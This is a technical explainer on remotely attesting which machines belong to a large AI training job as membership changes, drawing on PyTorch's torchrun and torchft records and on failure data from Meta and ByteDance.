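# Attesting a training cluster whose membership changes: views, epochs and outside verification

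## What cluster attestation certifies, and why a fixed list of machines fails

In remote attestation, a computer gives a distant party signed evidence of its hardware and the software it runs. A key inside the hardware signs the evidence, so the machine's owner cannot simply make it up. Cluster attestation extends this to a group of machines working on one task, such as the thousands of accelerators (graphics processing units, or GPUs, and similar chips) that train a large AI model.

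*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of research questions, gives two reasons to identify which chips belong to the same cluster. Hardware-based methods of checking a workload usually start from a list of the chips that run it, and such a list would also help show that a buyer of restricted chips complies with export controls. In both cases, the cluster's operator may have reason to misreport the list, so an outside verifier, a party that does not control the machines, has to check it.

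The obstacle is that the list keeps changing. Machines break down during training, and the operator replaces them while the job goes on.

### How a training job depends on its machines

Training repeats the same step many times. In each step, the accelerators run a batch of data through the model (the forward pass), work out how each parameter should change (the backward pass, which yields the gradients) and apply the change. A large model's parameters do not fit in one accelerator's memory, so developers shard the model, splitting its parameters into pieces and giving each accelerator one. Under PyTorch's *torch.distributed.fsdp.fully_shard* (2024), a function in a widely used training library, each accelerator stores only its own piece and gathers the others before each forward and backward pass.

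A replica is a group of accelerators that together hold one full copy of the model. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta arranges its replicas. Each has thousands of GPUs and trains on its own share of the data. Each GPU has a rank, a number that identifies its place in the replica. At the end of each step, GPUs with the same rank in all the replicas add up their gradients, and every replica then makes the same change to its copy of the model.

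Losing one machine can stop training, because its replica can no longer assemble the model without the missing shard, and the other replicas wait for gradients that will not arrive. In most large systems, every machine then goes back to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the job's state. The machines also have to rebuild their connections, since the communication software typically needs to know all its members at the start and cannot add or drop one later. Operators shorten the wait by keeping standby machines ready to replace failed ones.

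Meta's newer method removes the general restart. When a GPU fails, only its replica goes offline, and the rest keep training. When the replica returns, it copies a checkpoint from its peers while they continue. It contributes a gradient of zero for the step it missed, and the sum of all the gradients then brings it level with the others. This matters for attestation because a restart is a visible boundary at which someone could draw up a new list of machines. Under Meta's method, the membership shrinks and grows between steps, and a replica can be a member of the job for one step without training on any data.

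### From one attested device to an attested group

The standard vocabulary comes from *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. An attester, usually a device, produces evidence, which is a set of claims about its own hardware, firmware and software. Inside the attester, one environment measures another and signs the result. The two need to be isolated so that the measured software cannot forge its own report. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values, which are the measurements expected from a sound device and typically come from the manufacturer. The verifier then issues a signed result to a relying party, who uses it to make a decision. One organisation may play several roles. A regulator with enough expertise could be both verifier and relying party, while a less expert one might rely on a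 chip maker's verification service.

Old evidence is easy to replay, so the verifier can send the attester a nonce, an unpredictable number that the attester must include in what it signs. A matching nonce proves that the device signed after the verifier sent the number, but not that it took its measurements after that. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that the device's state might change as soon as it has produced the evidence, and they note that a genuine device is not necessarily an authorised one. A company that attests the laptops on its network may want to admit only those it owns, but a healthy laptop from the right manufacturer can belong to someone else. Similarly, proof that an accelerator is genuine does not show that it belongs to a particular training job.

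The standard describes a group as a composite device. Its example is a large router with several slots, each of which produces its own evidence. Only the main slot can reach the verifier, so it acts as lead attester, collecting the other slots' evidence and adding a claim about the layout of the whole router. Several routers that operate as one can do the same, with one router as lead attester. In a training cluster, the layout claim is the sensitive part because whoever controls the lead attester's software can influence which machines appear in it.

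Commercial services already attest small groups of GPUs. Intel's Trust Authority documentation (2026) describes a single request that covers up to eight NVIDIA GPUs. The client software collects evidence from every supported GPU on a server, all of it tied to one nonce. The reply contains one overall pass or fail and detailed claims for each GPU, including an identifier. In the fuller version of the check, Intel verifies the server's processor and passes the GPU evidence to NVIDIA, whose service compares it with reference values called golden measurements. A GPU left out of the request does not affect the overall result.

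At eight GPUs per request, a cluster of 100,000 would need 12,500 requests for one complete check. Research on swarms of small devices has faced a similar scaling problem. Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols*, compared 40 protocols that let a verifier check many devices together, often by merging their reports on the way. Some protocols return one yes or no for the whole group, and others return a list. Some count a device that fails to answer in time as compromised, while others put silent devices in a separate category. A training cluster would need a list, because a single "no" for 100,000 accelerators would not show which ones had failed, and a separate category for silent machines, because machines there fall silent for ordinary reasons.

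### Four servers at noon

A small example shows what goes wrong with a fixed list. At noon a verifier certifies a job that runs on four servers, A, B, C and D. The certificate combines two kinds of statement:

- Each of the four servers is genuine, and its measurements matched the reference values at noon.
- The job runs on these four servers and on no others.

The hardware evidence supports the first statement directly. The second depends on whoever drew up the list, and it goes out of date when the membership changes. At 12:20 server C fails and the operator brings in a standby, E. By 12:21 every signature on the certificate is still valid, but it includes C, which has left, and omits E, which is now training.

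A certificate that lists a fixed set of machines is wrong about every listed machine that is not in the job and every machine in the job that is not listed. Each time a new machine replaces an original one, the certificate becomes wrong about two more machines. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, or 80 a day. If the operator replaced a different original server with a new one after each failure, a certificate for the whole cluster would be wrong about 160 servers after one day.

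An expiry time limits how old the certificate can get, but nobody knows in advance when the next machine will fail. The verifier could also issue a new, accurate certificate at 12:21 for A, B, D and E. But the two certificates would not cover the time between them, so they would not show when C left or whether it went to work on an undeclared job. They also would not rule out a fifth server that joined at 12:05 and was gone by 12:15. An operator who dishonestly substituted machines would get the same two certificates as one who made honest repairs.

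### Membership views and three meanings of "epoch"

Long before large AI clusters existed, computer scientists studied how a group of programs can keep track of its own members. *Exploiting Virtual Synchrony in Distributed Systems* (Birman and Joseph, 1987) describes ISIS, a system built at Cornell University in which programs on different computers worked together as a group. Their idea, virtual synchrony, was that the group should behave as if events such as messages, failures and arrivals happened instantly and in the same order for every member. When a member failed, the others were notified as though the failed member had broadcast the news as its last act. In the conference version, Birman and Joseph add that every member receives the same sequence of membership changes, and that the member list runs from oldest to youngest, so all members share the same ranking without exchanging more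 messages. A new member receives the group's current state before it starts taking requests. The software kept what they called membership views. In a training cluster, a membership view is the agreed list of machines that belong to the job at one time, and a view change is the step from one list to the next.

ISIS could rely on its members' honesty because Birman and Joseph excluded Byzantine failures, in which a process takes maliciously incorrect actions. An outside verifier cannot assume that an operator is honest. A view is also only an agreement about which members belong, and in ISIS a member that was merely slow to respond could lose its place as if it had crashed. Attestation adds evidence of what each listed machine is and runs, but the verifier needs the view to know which machines to check.

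Three fields use the word "epoch" differently. In machine learning it usually means one complete pass over the training data. In attestation, Birkholz and colleagues use it for the time when a device produced its evidence. In one of their schemes, a distributor regularly sends out a new epoch identifier, and devices put the latest one into their evidence in place of a nonce. Many devices can use the same identifier, so the verifier does not have to store a separate nonce for each. The third meaning is the membership epoch, the run of training steps during which one membership view holds.

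Freshness epochs start at regular intervals, while a new membership epoch starts only when the membership changes. In the example, the first membership epoch lasts from noon to 12:20. If a distributor sent a new identifier every five minutes from noon, that membership epoch would span four freshness epochs. It would also contain about 60 training steps at about 20 seconds each, the average that Salpekar and colleagues give for normal steps. A data epoch might take weeks and span thousands of view changes.

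### An open question since 2024, and three candidate answers

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* identified remote attestation for "disaggregated machines", whose separate components work together over a network, as an open problem. It also noted that confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield a workload from the machine's owner and to attest to it, mostly did not extend across several accelerators. A year later, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still listed the use of such hardware across many servers and GPUs as a research question. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the lack of multi-GPU support as the central limitation.

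That last description is out of date. Intel's service attests several GPUs together, and NVIDIA says that confidential computing on its Vera Rubin NVL72 system covers the full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors. For customers without access to such features, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a method that times how long each part of a rented GPU takes to reach different regions of its memory, and turns the pattern into a small certificate of the chip's identity, class and rough location. The method needs no vendor key, but it provides little information about which other chips share the job.

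Vendors can now attest a group when the hardware marks the group's boundary, as a server or a rack does. Joining separate components into one trusted system is less settled. Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, still counted it among the field's challenges in June 2026, because an attacker might relay evidence from one device through another or substitute a component. The boundary of a training job is harder still to attest, because software sets it and it changes whenever a machine is replaced.

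What, then, should a certificate for such a job certify? There are three candidate answers.

One option is to certify a larger fixed set. If the noon certificate had covered a pool of five servers, with E as a standby, the statement "this job runs only on machines from this pool" would have remained true after the replacement. That may be enough for a verifier who only wants to know that no unapproved hardware took part. However, the statement does not show which four servers were training at a given moment, and it becomes false once the operator brings in a machine from outside the pool.

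Another option is to certify a sequence of views, called a view chain. One record would list machines A, B, C and D for steps 1 to 60, and the next would list A, B, D and E from step 61. Each record would contain a cryptographic hash of the previous one, so the later records would reveal any change to an earlier one. A view chain records when each machine is replaced and requires new evidence mainly from the new machine. However, somebody has to sign each change. The natural candidate is the coordinator, the service that decides which machines are in the current view, but the operator normally runs it.

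The remaining option is to certify each chip alone and reconstruct the group later. Every accelerator would keep a signed record of which jobs it worked on and when, and the verifier would work out the membership from those records. This avoids relying on a coordinator, but it has trouble with machine failures, which are what make membership hard to follow. Server C has failed and may be unable to hand over its record, and the verifier can't tell a missing record from a machine that was never there. The records also need comparable times, and Birkholz and colleagues note that many of today's protected environments lack a trustworthy clock of their own.

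## PyTorch's elastic training: how a job agrees on and numbers its members

A view chain needs a list of members, a number for each list and a clear point at which one list replaces another. Training software already produces much of this, because machines cannot add up their gradients until they agree on who is taking part. PyTorch's standard launcher, torchrun, stops the whole job after every membership change and gathers the members again, while its newer library, torchft, lets the healthy replicas keep training. Both exist to keep jobs running, so their records may be worth much less to an outside verifier than to the operator.

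### torchrun: stop, gather, restart

torchrun runs a supervising program, the agent, on each server. The agents start the workers, which are the processes that do the training, usually one per accelerator. Before any worker starts, the agents hold a rendezvous. PyTorch's *Rendezvous* (2021) describes this as the point where all participants agree on the same list of members and on everyone's role.

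Suppose an operator sets a job to run on at least three servers and at most four, and starts it on A, B, C and D.

1. Each server joins and waits at a barrier. No server can go on until at least three have arrived.
2. When the fourth arrives, the group has reached its maximum and the rendezvous ends at once. With only three, the servers would wait another 30 seconds by default in case a fourth was on its way. If three never arrived, the attempt would fail after ten minutes.
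3. Every member receives the same view of the membership and its own rank, from 0 to 3.
4. The agents start the workers, and training begins.

A server that arrives late can only announce that it is waiting, and must wait for the existing group to break up. It cannot form a second group for the same job. PyTorch calls this exclusivity. An outside verifier needs it too, because with two groups the job would have two different membership lists at the same moment.

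When server C fails, torchrun kills all the surviving workers, and A, B and D go back to the barrier. Servers send a heartbeat, a "still alive" message, every five seconds, and a server counts as dead after three failed attempts. Three servers are enough to continue, so the group forms without C after its 30-second wait, and the workers load the last checkpoint. When C comes back, it registers as waiting. The other agents check for waiting servers from time to time, and when they find C, the whole job restarts a second time to let it in.

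These restarts are slow. *LiveR* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) timed a restart on 32 GPUs at 127 seconds, including 55 seconds to load the checkpoint and 70 to rebuild the connections and warm up.

Ranks can also change at each restart. If D had rank 3 in the group of four, it needs a new rank in the group of three, where ranks run from 0 to 2. PyTorch warns that even a server that stays may receive a different rank. A rank therefore identifies a server only within a particular rendezvous.

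PyTorch's code numbers each rendezvous with a round counter in the agents' shared state. The counter goes up by one once the last member of a completed group has left. Each round is a membership view, and each restart is a view change. In the example, round 0 has A, B, C and D, round 1 has A, B and D, and round 2 has all four again.

### torchft: a quorum for every step

torchft avoids the general restart by treating a whole replica as the unit that fails and returns, as Salpekar and colleagues do at Meta. The coordinator is a service called the Lighthouse. Each replica has a manager, a program that speaks to the Lighthouse on behalf of all the replica's workers and sends it a heartbeat every tenth of a second by default.

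PyTorch's *Manager* describes a cycle in which the manager requests a quorum, the set of replicas that will take part, from the Lighthouse at the start of each step. The Lighthouse collects requests from the healthy replicas and returns the same list to all of them if the list reaches the operator's minimum size. The replicas then compute and add up their gradients. Before a replica changes its copy of the model, its workers check whether any of them hit an error. If one did, the whole replica discards the step, and the manager sets up new connections for the next attempt.

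The Lighthouse's answer is a Quorum object. As PyTorch's *Coordination (Low Level API)* lists them, its fields are:

- quorum_id, a whole number that identifies the current quorum;
- participants, the list of replicas;
- created, the time at which the server formed the quorum.

Each participant has an entry with its replica_id (a text label), its network address, its number of workers and the step it has reached. The step is recorded for each participant because replicas can be at different steps. A replica that has just restarted is behind the others, and the Lighthouse passes on the highest step number so that the replica can catch up to that step.

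torchft forms a quorum at every step, but quorum_id does not go up at every step. The Lighthouse's code compares the new list of replica IDs with the previous list and adds one if they differ. It also adds one when a replica reports that it failed to commit a step, since the replicas then need fresh connections even if none of them has left. An increase in quorum_id is therefore a hint that the membership changed, and a verifier would have to compare the lists to be sure.

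Logs from a real failure fit this rule. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Large-Scale Training*, ran torchft on a test cluster of 32 AMD GPUs, training a model with 8 billion parameters in two replicas. When one replica failed, the other reconfigured at step 247 for quorum_id 5, then committed steps 248 and 249 alone. If quorum_id rose at every step, it would have been near 247 by then. The failed replica later fetched the model from its healthy peer in 0.56 seconds and rejoined.

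### Four replicas, one failure, three views

In this example, a torchft job with four replicas, A, B, C and D, starts at noon from step 0, and each step takes 20 seconds. Replica C fails during step 100 and is ready to return at step 140.

| quorum_id | Participants | Step each one reports at the start | Created (about) | Steps committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 0 for all | 12:00 | 0 to 99 |
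| 2 | A, B, D | 100 for all | 12:33 | 100 to 139 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | 140 for A, B and D; 0 for C | 12:47 | 140 onwards |

The first row stands for about a hundred Quorum objects, one per step, all with the same quorum_id and participants. Together they make up one membership epoch. When C fails, the other replicas get an error while adding up gradients and discard their attempt at step 100. The step counter advances only when a step succeeds, so A, B and D retry step 100 under quorum 2. At step 140, C reappears in the list with a reported step of 0 because its software has restarted. It copies the current model from a peer before it contributes again.

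The manager also tracks the total number of batches committed across replicas. By the end of step 139 the total is 520, from four replicas for 100 steps and three replicas for 40. It would have been 560 if C had never failed. A verifier could compare this total with the list of views and would find a mismatch if an operator had edited only one of them. This check is weak because an operator who can edit one can usually edit both.

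PyTorch's *Assumptions and Recommendations* requires at least one replica to belong to both the old and the new membership, so that the current model carries over. If A, B and D all vanished at step 140 just as C returned, C would have no replica to copy the model from. The Lighthouse therefore has a setting that makes it wait a while for members of the previous quorum before it forms a new one. The overlap rule is also useful to a verifier, because a change to an entirely new set of replicas is either a restart from a checkpoint or a different job.

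The table lists replicas, and a replica may contain thousands of accelerators. To get a list of machines, a verifier would also need the membership of each replica. Operators can launch each torchft replica through torchrun, whose rendezvous lists the servers inside it. A full membership view would then have two levels, with the quorum of replicas at the top and each replica's rendezvous round below. An operator could swap a server inside replica C while C was offline, and the top level would look the same as if the original server had come back.

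### Changing the layout without changing the members

After a view change, the remaining machines may have to reshard, which means redistributing the model's state and work among themselves. How they do it depends on the layout, the plan that assigns each part of the job to an accelerator. Developers combine three ways of dividing the work:

- in data parallelism, each replica processes different data;
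- in tensor parallelism, several accelerators share every layer, and each holds a slice of its matrices;
- in pipeline parallelism, different accelerators hold different layers and pass their results along.

Multiplying the three degrees gives the number of accelerators. With 3 replicas, 4-way tensor parallelism and 8 pipeline stages, a job needs 96.

In one test, *ELASWAVE* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) used this layout to train a 34-billion-parameter model on 12 servers with eight Huawei Ascend 910B accelerators each. Each replica had 32 accelerators. If one server fails, torchft drops the entire replica, including 24 accelerators that still work, whereas ElasWave keeps those 24 in the job. It divides the failed server's data among the accelerators that hold the same layers in other replicas. For example, if three accelerators were each processing two examples at a time and one fails,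 the remaining two process three each, so the total stays at six. This slows the affected pipeline stage, so ElasWave moves some of its layers to other stages. It restores lost optimizer state, the running statistics that training needs in addition to the parameters, from copies that neighbouring workers keep in ordinary memory.

With one server gone, ElasWave trained this model 60% faster than torchft. In groups of 8 to 64 accelerators, it repaired the connections between them in 0.15 to 0.37 seconds, while a full rebuild took 12 to 16 seconds. These times don't include moving layers.

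The choice between the two systems also affects what a verifier has to track. Under torchft, 24 working accelerators leave the membership, and the Quorum object does not record what they do until their replica returns. They could be waiting for a repair or running an undeclared job. Under ElasWave, only the eight accelerators of the failed server leave, so the verifier has less idle hardware to account for, but the layout changes more often.

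LiveR handles changes the operator knows about in advance, such as a cloud provider reclaiming discounted machines at two minutes' notice. It prepares the new configuration in the background while the old one keeps training. New workers warm up with simulated communication so they don't hold up the others. At the end of a step, training pauses, the model's state moves across the network one layer at a time, and the job switches to the new configuration. On 32 NVIDIA A800 GPUs, Liu and colleagues measured pauses of 2 to 6 seconds, 14 to 23 times shorter than a restart from a checkpoint. A sudden failure still requires the checkpoint, because LiveR can't copy state from a machine it can no longer reach. LiveR's pauses of 2 to 6 seconds and ElasWave's fraction of a second cover different parts of recovery from different kinds of event.

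In one test of LiveR, Liu and colleagues changed the layout of a 1.7-billion-parameter model at step 160 of training, from 2-way tensor parallelism with two pipeline stages to 4-way tensor parallelism with a single stage. Both layouts use four GPUs for each copy of the model. In the first, two GPUs hold the first half of the layers and the other two hold the second half. In the second, each GPU holds a quarter of every layer. The change alters what each GPU stores and computes, but the same four GPUs can be members before and after. The resulting parameters exactly matched a reference copy.

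LiveR gives each configuration a generation id that only goes up. A change like this one starts a new generation even though nobody has joined or left. torchft's quorum_id follows the membership and is unrelated to the layout inside a replica. A verifier who wants to know which hardware took part in a job needs only the membership, and has no reason to collect new evidence from every chip when the layout changes. A verifier who wants to repeat one accelerator's share of a step and compare the results also needs the layout to know what that accelerator should have computed. It makes sense to record the two counters as separate fields, because a view record with only one of them would mislead some readers.

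### The records as evidence for an outside verifier

If the operator of the four-replica job handed over every Quorum object from the run, how much could a verifier who distrusts the operator conclude from them?

The names are a problem because the operator chooses them. In torchrun, a server goes by its network address, which the software looks up from the hostname if the operator doesn't provide one. In torchft, the replica_id is a text string, and Hou and colleagues set it to a plain number when they launch each replica. Neither system's documented records have a field for a hardware key or attestation evidence. The AMD platform can replace a failed replica with GPUs taken from less important jobs, and it ensures that the replacement gets the right ID. In the example, the "C" in quorum 3 could therefore be the original hardware or different machines. A participant's entry has an optional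 data field where a replica could put a fingerprint of its attestation evidence, but torchft has no documented step for checking it.

The records are also unsigned. When torchrun keeps its shared state in etcd, a separate database, connections are unencrypted by default, but the operator can turn on encryption with client certificates. Encryption would stop an intruder from altering messages in transit, but it would not produce a signed statement that the operator could show to someone else later. torchft's Lighthouse client takes only an address and a timeout, with no password or key. As far as the documented interface shows, any process that can reach the Lighthouse can ask to join the quorum under any name.

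Old views do not last long. torchrun's agents overwrite the previous state with each new one, and in etcd the state expires after two hours by default. Hou and colleagues describe the Lighthouse as keeping little more than the current quorum and the step numbers. They see this as an advantage because a service that stores little is easier to keep available. The remaining history is in log files, such as the lines that mention quorum_id 5, and these files are ordinary text on the operator's own disks.

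A dishonest server can rewrite the current view despite torchrun's check on writes. A server that reads the shared state also receives a fencing token, which marks that version, and must present the token when writing a new state. If another server has changed the state in the meantime, the token no longer matches and the write fails. This prevents honest servers from accidentally overwriting each other's changes, but a dishonest server can read the latest token and use it to write any state. The administrator of the etcd database can also change the state, as can the administrator of the Lighthouse. In most clusters, all of these people work for the operator.

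Even an honest operator can end up with two conflicting histories. PyTorch warns that if some replicas connect to one Lighthouse and the rest to another, each group can form its own quorum. In a job with four replicas and a minimum of two, A and B could train as one group while C and D trained as another, and each Lighthouse would issue consistent records. PyTorch's remedy is to set the minimum to a majority, which is three in this job. Any two groups of three would share at least two replicas, so they cannot both form at once if each replica connects to only one Lighthouse. However, the job then stops when two replicas fail. The remedy also works only if everyone knows how many replicas exist. An operator who can invent replica IDs can create a majority at as many Lighthouses as needed, which is another reason to tie the IDs to hardware.

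Even genuine records would not prove that every member did work. Like a returning replica in Meta's system, a torchft spare can be in the quorum while it contributes gradients of zero. A replica can also drop out for reasons unrelated to its hardware. For example, if its request for a quorum times out, its software crashes and it loses its place. The Quorum object has no field for why a member left, so a verifier sees only that C was in one list and missing from the next.

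PyTorch's records could form the basis of a view chain, but they are weak evidence by themselves. They contain the member list, the number, the time and the step, and they change when membership changes. To convince an outsider, the operator would have to turn them into a view chain, with identities rooted in hardware keys, and keep the whole chain. Someone other than the operator, or software that the operator cannot secretly alter, would have to sign it, as Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework does for its own membership.

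The amount of signing is modest. At 20 seconds a step, torchft would form 4,320 quorums a day, but most would repeat the previous one. Salpekar and colleagues estimate 80 failures a day for 100,000 GPUs. If each failure were followed by a return, membership would change about 160 times a day. A signer could cover the day with about 160 records, provided the verifier had grounds to trust the coordinator to report every change.

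## Production training at Meta and ByteDance: how often machines leave, and why

The number of view records an operator has to sign depends on how often machines leave and return, and the contents of each record should depend on why they left. Meta and ByteDance have published detailed accounts of failures in their largest training jobs. Meta's figures give a high estimate of the number of views, and ByteDance's suggest that many machines that leave a job are not broken.

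### Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs

Meta's method, Fault Tolerant Hybrid-Shared Data Parallelism (FT-HSDP), replaces the general restart, which takes up more of the training time as clusters grow. At about 32,000 GPUs, restarts took up 3% to 5% of Meta's training time. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect each restart to take up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart would leave 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. Restarts take longer at this scale partly because more GPUs have to connect to each other. Setting up the connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

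Salpekar and colleagues ran one full-scale test of FT-HSDP, on 98,000 H100 GPUs in four data-centre buildings. The job had 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each. They killed one replica and timed how long the other eleven stood still:

- about 3 minutes after the failure, while the software detected it, formed a new group and repeated the interrupted step;
- about 100 seconds more when the replica came back.

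The measured total was therefore about 4 minutes 40 seconds. The published figure of 3 minutes leaves out two delays of 45 seconds each, one from a feature that smooths sudden changes in power use and one from a bug. The team had found solutions to both problems but had not yet repeated the test.

The rise in effective training time from 44% to 80% is a calculation. It assumes that in every 18 minutes the job trains with all 12 replicas for 8 minutes, stands still for 3 and trains with 11 replicas for 7:

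(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, but only 11/12 gives 80%. With the measured stall of 4 minutes 40 seconds, the same calculation gives 72%, still far better than 44%. The 18-minute interval is less certain, because Salpekar and colleagues call it an estimate in one place and attribute it to "production data" in another.

Meta has settled on 10 to 20 replicas. With more replicas, each failure would take fewer GPUs offline, but every replica has to hold a full copy of the model's state, and memory would run short. The top level of a membership view therefore has very few entries (12 in the test). However, one broken GPU removes its whole replica of 8,192 GPUs from the job.

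At the start of each step, the replicas query a consensus service to find out which of them are healthy. The service is a small group of servers that can agree on an answer even if some of them crash. When Meta tested this by emulating 100,000 GPUs on ordinary processors, the query took 9 seconds, nearly half as long as a normal step. Engineers cut it to 700 milliseconds in the emulation and later measured the same delay on the real cluster. A view record could start from the query's answer, so the job would not need a separate membership check.

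*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) calls a replica's departure the shrink phase and its return the grow phase. Each phase is a view change, and a global coordinator directs both.

### How many views a day

Counting one departure and one return for each of 80 failures gives 160 views a day. At that rate, the average view lasts 9 minutes, or 27 steps.

The true number would be a little lower, because some failures would hit a replica that was already offline. With 12 replicas and a 10-minute repair, about four of the 80 failures would do so, leaving slightly over 150 views.

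Counts from other jobs suggest that 80 failures a day is at the high end. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports evictions from two jobs with 9,600 GPUs each. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by Lablup, a company that makes software for managing GPU clusters, covers a smaller cluster in Korea and cites Meta's count for Llama 3. The last column below scales each count in proportion to the number of GPUs, assuming eight per server.

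| Job or cluster | What the operator counted | Per day at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | one failure every 18 minutes | 80 |
| Korean cluster, 504 GPUs | 17 failures in 55 days | 61 |
| Meta, Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 419 interruptions in 54 days | 47 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 29 |
| ByteDance, one-month job, 9,600 GPUs | 80 evictions | 28 |
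| ByteDance, three-month job, 9,600 GPUs | 143 evictions | 17 |

The counts are not fully comparable because an interruption may not remove any machine, while one eviction can remove several. The recovery method also affects the number of views. At ByteDance, the whole job stops and restarts with a standby in place of the faulty machine, so each eviction creates one new view instead of two. Together, these counts suggest that a job with 100,000 GPUs would go through between 17 and 160 views a day.

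Collecting fresh evidence could be much more work than signing the records. When a replica fails, FT-HSDP finds replacements for the faulty GPUs and then reboots every GPU in the replica. A verifier who accepted only evidence from after the latest reboot would have to check all 1,024 of the replica's servers each time. At 80 returns a day, that is about 82,000 checks a day, or nearly one a second. Checking only the replacement servers might take just 80 checks a day, but it would miss any change to the software on the other servers.

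### Where one epoch ends and the next begins

A view record must include the step number at which the old view ends. Under FT-HSDP, a failure mid-step can leave the surviving replicas at different steps. In an example from Salpekar and colleagues with four replicas, a GPU in Replica 0 fails during step 99, after exchanging gradients with its counterpart in Replica 1 but not yet with those in Replicas 2 and 3.

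1. In each surviving replica, the leading GPU asks all the others whether they finished the exchange.
2. In Replica 1 they all did, so it updates its model and moves on to step 100.
3. In Replicas 2 and 3 some did not, so both replicas discard their gradients and prepare to retry step 99.
4. The replicas then compare their step numbers. Replicas 2 and 3 find that they are behind. They copy the model from Replica 1 and send gradients of zero for step 100.

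Meta could have made every replica repeat step 99, but that would have thrown away the work that Replica 1 had finished.

In this example, it is hard to say when the first membership epoch ended. Replica 1 completed step 99 with all four replicas as members. Replicas 2 and 3 never completed that step, yet the model they now hold includes its result. A workable rule is that a step belongs to the view whose gradients went into the surviving copy of the model. By this rule, the four-replica epoch includes step 99, although Replica 0 was dead by the end of that step. The record should also list the last step each replica completed itself, so that a verifier can explain any mismatch between the record and a replica's own logs.

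A system can avoid the problem by making every machine wait. *PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replaces failed machines without restarting the job. All machines pause at the same step boundary, agree on the new membership and resume from the last completed step. They discard any partial work, and no new recovery starts until the current one is complete. The paper calls each repair a "recovery epoch", which is another use of the word "epoch". A view chain would be simple to draw up for such a system, because every machine has the same last step. Recovery took about 40 seconds in tests on up to 512 GPUs, but Meta's experience with connection times suggests that the pause would be longer with 100,000.

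Step numbers can also repeat. Meta saves a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, so a restart of the whole job can repeat up to 100 steps, possibly on different machines. ByteDance's engineers sometimes go back several steps on purpose after changing the code, to check that the new version reproduces the old results exactly. The same step number might then belong to two different views. A record therefore needs a restart counter next to the step number so that a verifier can tell which attempt it describes.

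### Members that contribute nothing

At step 100 in Meta's example, the job has three members, but only Replica 1 trains on any data. The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever a repaired replica returns. A membership view lists the machines that were able to contribute, some of which may not have done so.

A verifier checking for unapproved hardware needs the full membership list, since a replica that sends zeros still holds a copy of the model, while a verifier estimating how much computation went into the model needs to know which members did work. In Meta's test set-up, 80 catch-up steps a day would add about 3,600 GPU-hours of membership without training, only 0.15% of the cluster's total.

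Replicas' offline time is 30 times as large. If one replica in 12 is offline for 10 minutes in every 18, 4.6% of the cluster's GPU time, or about 109,000 GPU-hours a day, falls outside the membership. As with the idle accelerators under torchft, the records would not show what these machines were doing, and an operator could fake departures to increase the total.

FT-HSDP already stores data that could help separate membership from contribution. At every step it saves each GPU's position in the training data to a single file, so a replica can resume where it stopped and the job trains on every batch exactly once. If a replica's position does not move during a step, the replica probably contributed nothing to that step. A view record could include a hash of this file for the first and last step of each epoch. The operator writes the file, so the hash would only stop the operator from changing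 it later.

Membership can also affect the training calculation. Salpekar and colleagues tested on 256 GPUs whether missing replicas make the final model worse. They found no clear difference in quality, even with three replicas gone for 4,000 steps at a time, though progress fluctuated in the short term. To reduce the fluctuations, they recommend multiplying the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the model, by the square root of the share of replicas that are healthy. With 11 of 12 replicas healthy, the learning rate would fall by about 4%. A verifier recomputing a step would therefore need the correct number of healthy replicas, and a false number in the record would produce a mismatch.

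### ByteDance evicts whole groups on suspicion

ByteRobust is the system that ByteDance uses to detect failures and restart its training jobs. Wan and colleagues counted incidents in 778,135 jobs over three months and sorted them into three types:

- about 39,700 explicit failures, in which an error message or exit code gave a clear sign of what was wrong;
- about 6,100 implicit failures, in which a job hung, slowed down or produced invalid numbers without a clear sign of the source;
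- 9,582 manual restarts, in which engineers stopped a job to change its code or data.

These are the sums of the paper's detailed list. Its introduction gives slightly lower totals of 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures.

Many incidents did not change the membership, so a log of interruptions would be a poor substitute for a log of views. In 19 jobs with at least 9,600 GPUs each, ByteRobust resolved 33% of the failures by immediately evicting a machine, 23% by restarting the job on the same machines, and 9% by returning to older code.

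In one kind of implicit failure, a machine hangs and the others soon stop too, because they are waiting for its results. ByteRobust then collects a stack trace from every training process, which shows what part of the program the process is running. It assumes that the largest groups of identical traces come from healthy machines and treats the rest as outliers. It then looks for a parallel group (a set of machines that share one part of the work) containing all the outliers, and evicts the entire group.

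Wan and colleagues illustrate this with 16 machines, numbered 0 to 15. Machine 15 hangs. Machine 14 is waiting to send data, and machines 12 and 13 are waiting to receive data. The other 12 have finished and are waiting at the end of the step. The four outliers belong to the same pipeline, so ByteRobust removes them all without finding out which one caused the problem.

ByteDance accepts these extra evictions because waiting for a precise diagnosis could leave thousands of GPUs idle. In a 9,600-GPU job, evicting a pipeline group removes eight machines, of which usually only one or two are faulty.

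Evicting whole groups may remove many healthy machines. In the two large jobs, ByteRobust evicted a whole group 24 times and evicted machines after ordinary checks 199 times. If each group had eight machines and each ordinary eviction removed one, whole-group evictions would have caused nearly half of the 391 departures, and about 40% of all the machines that left would have been healthy.

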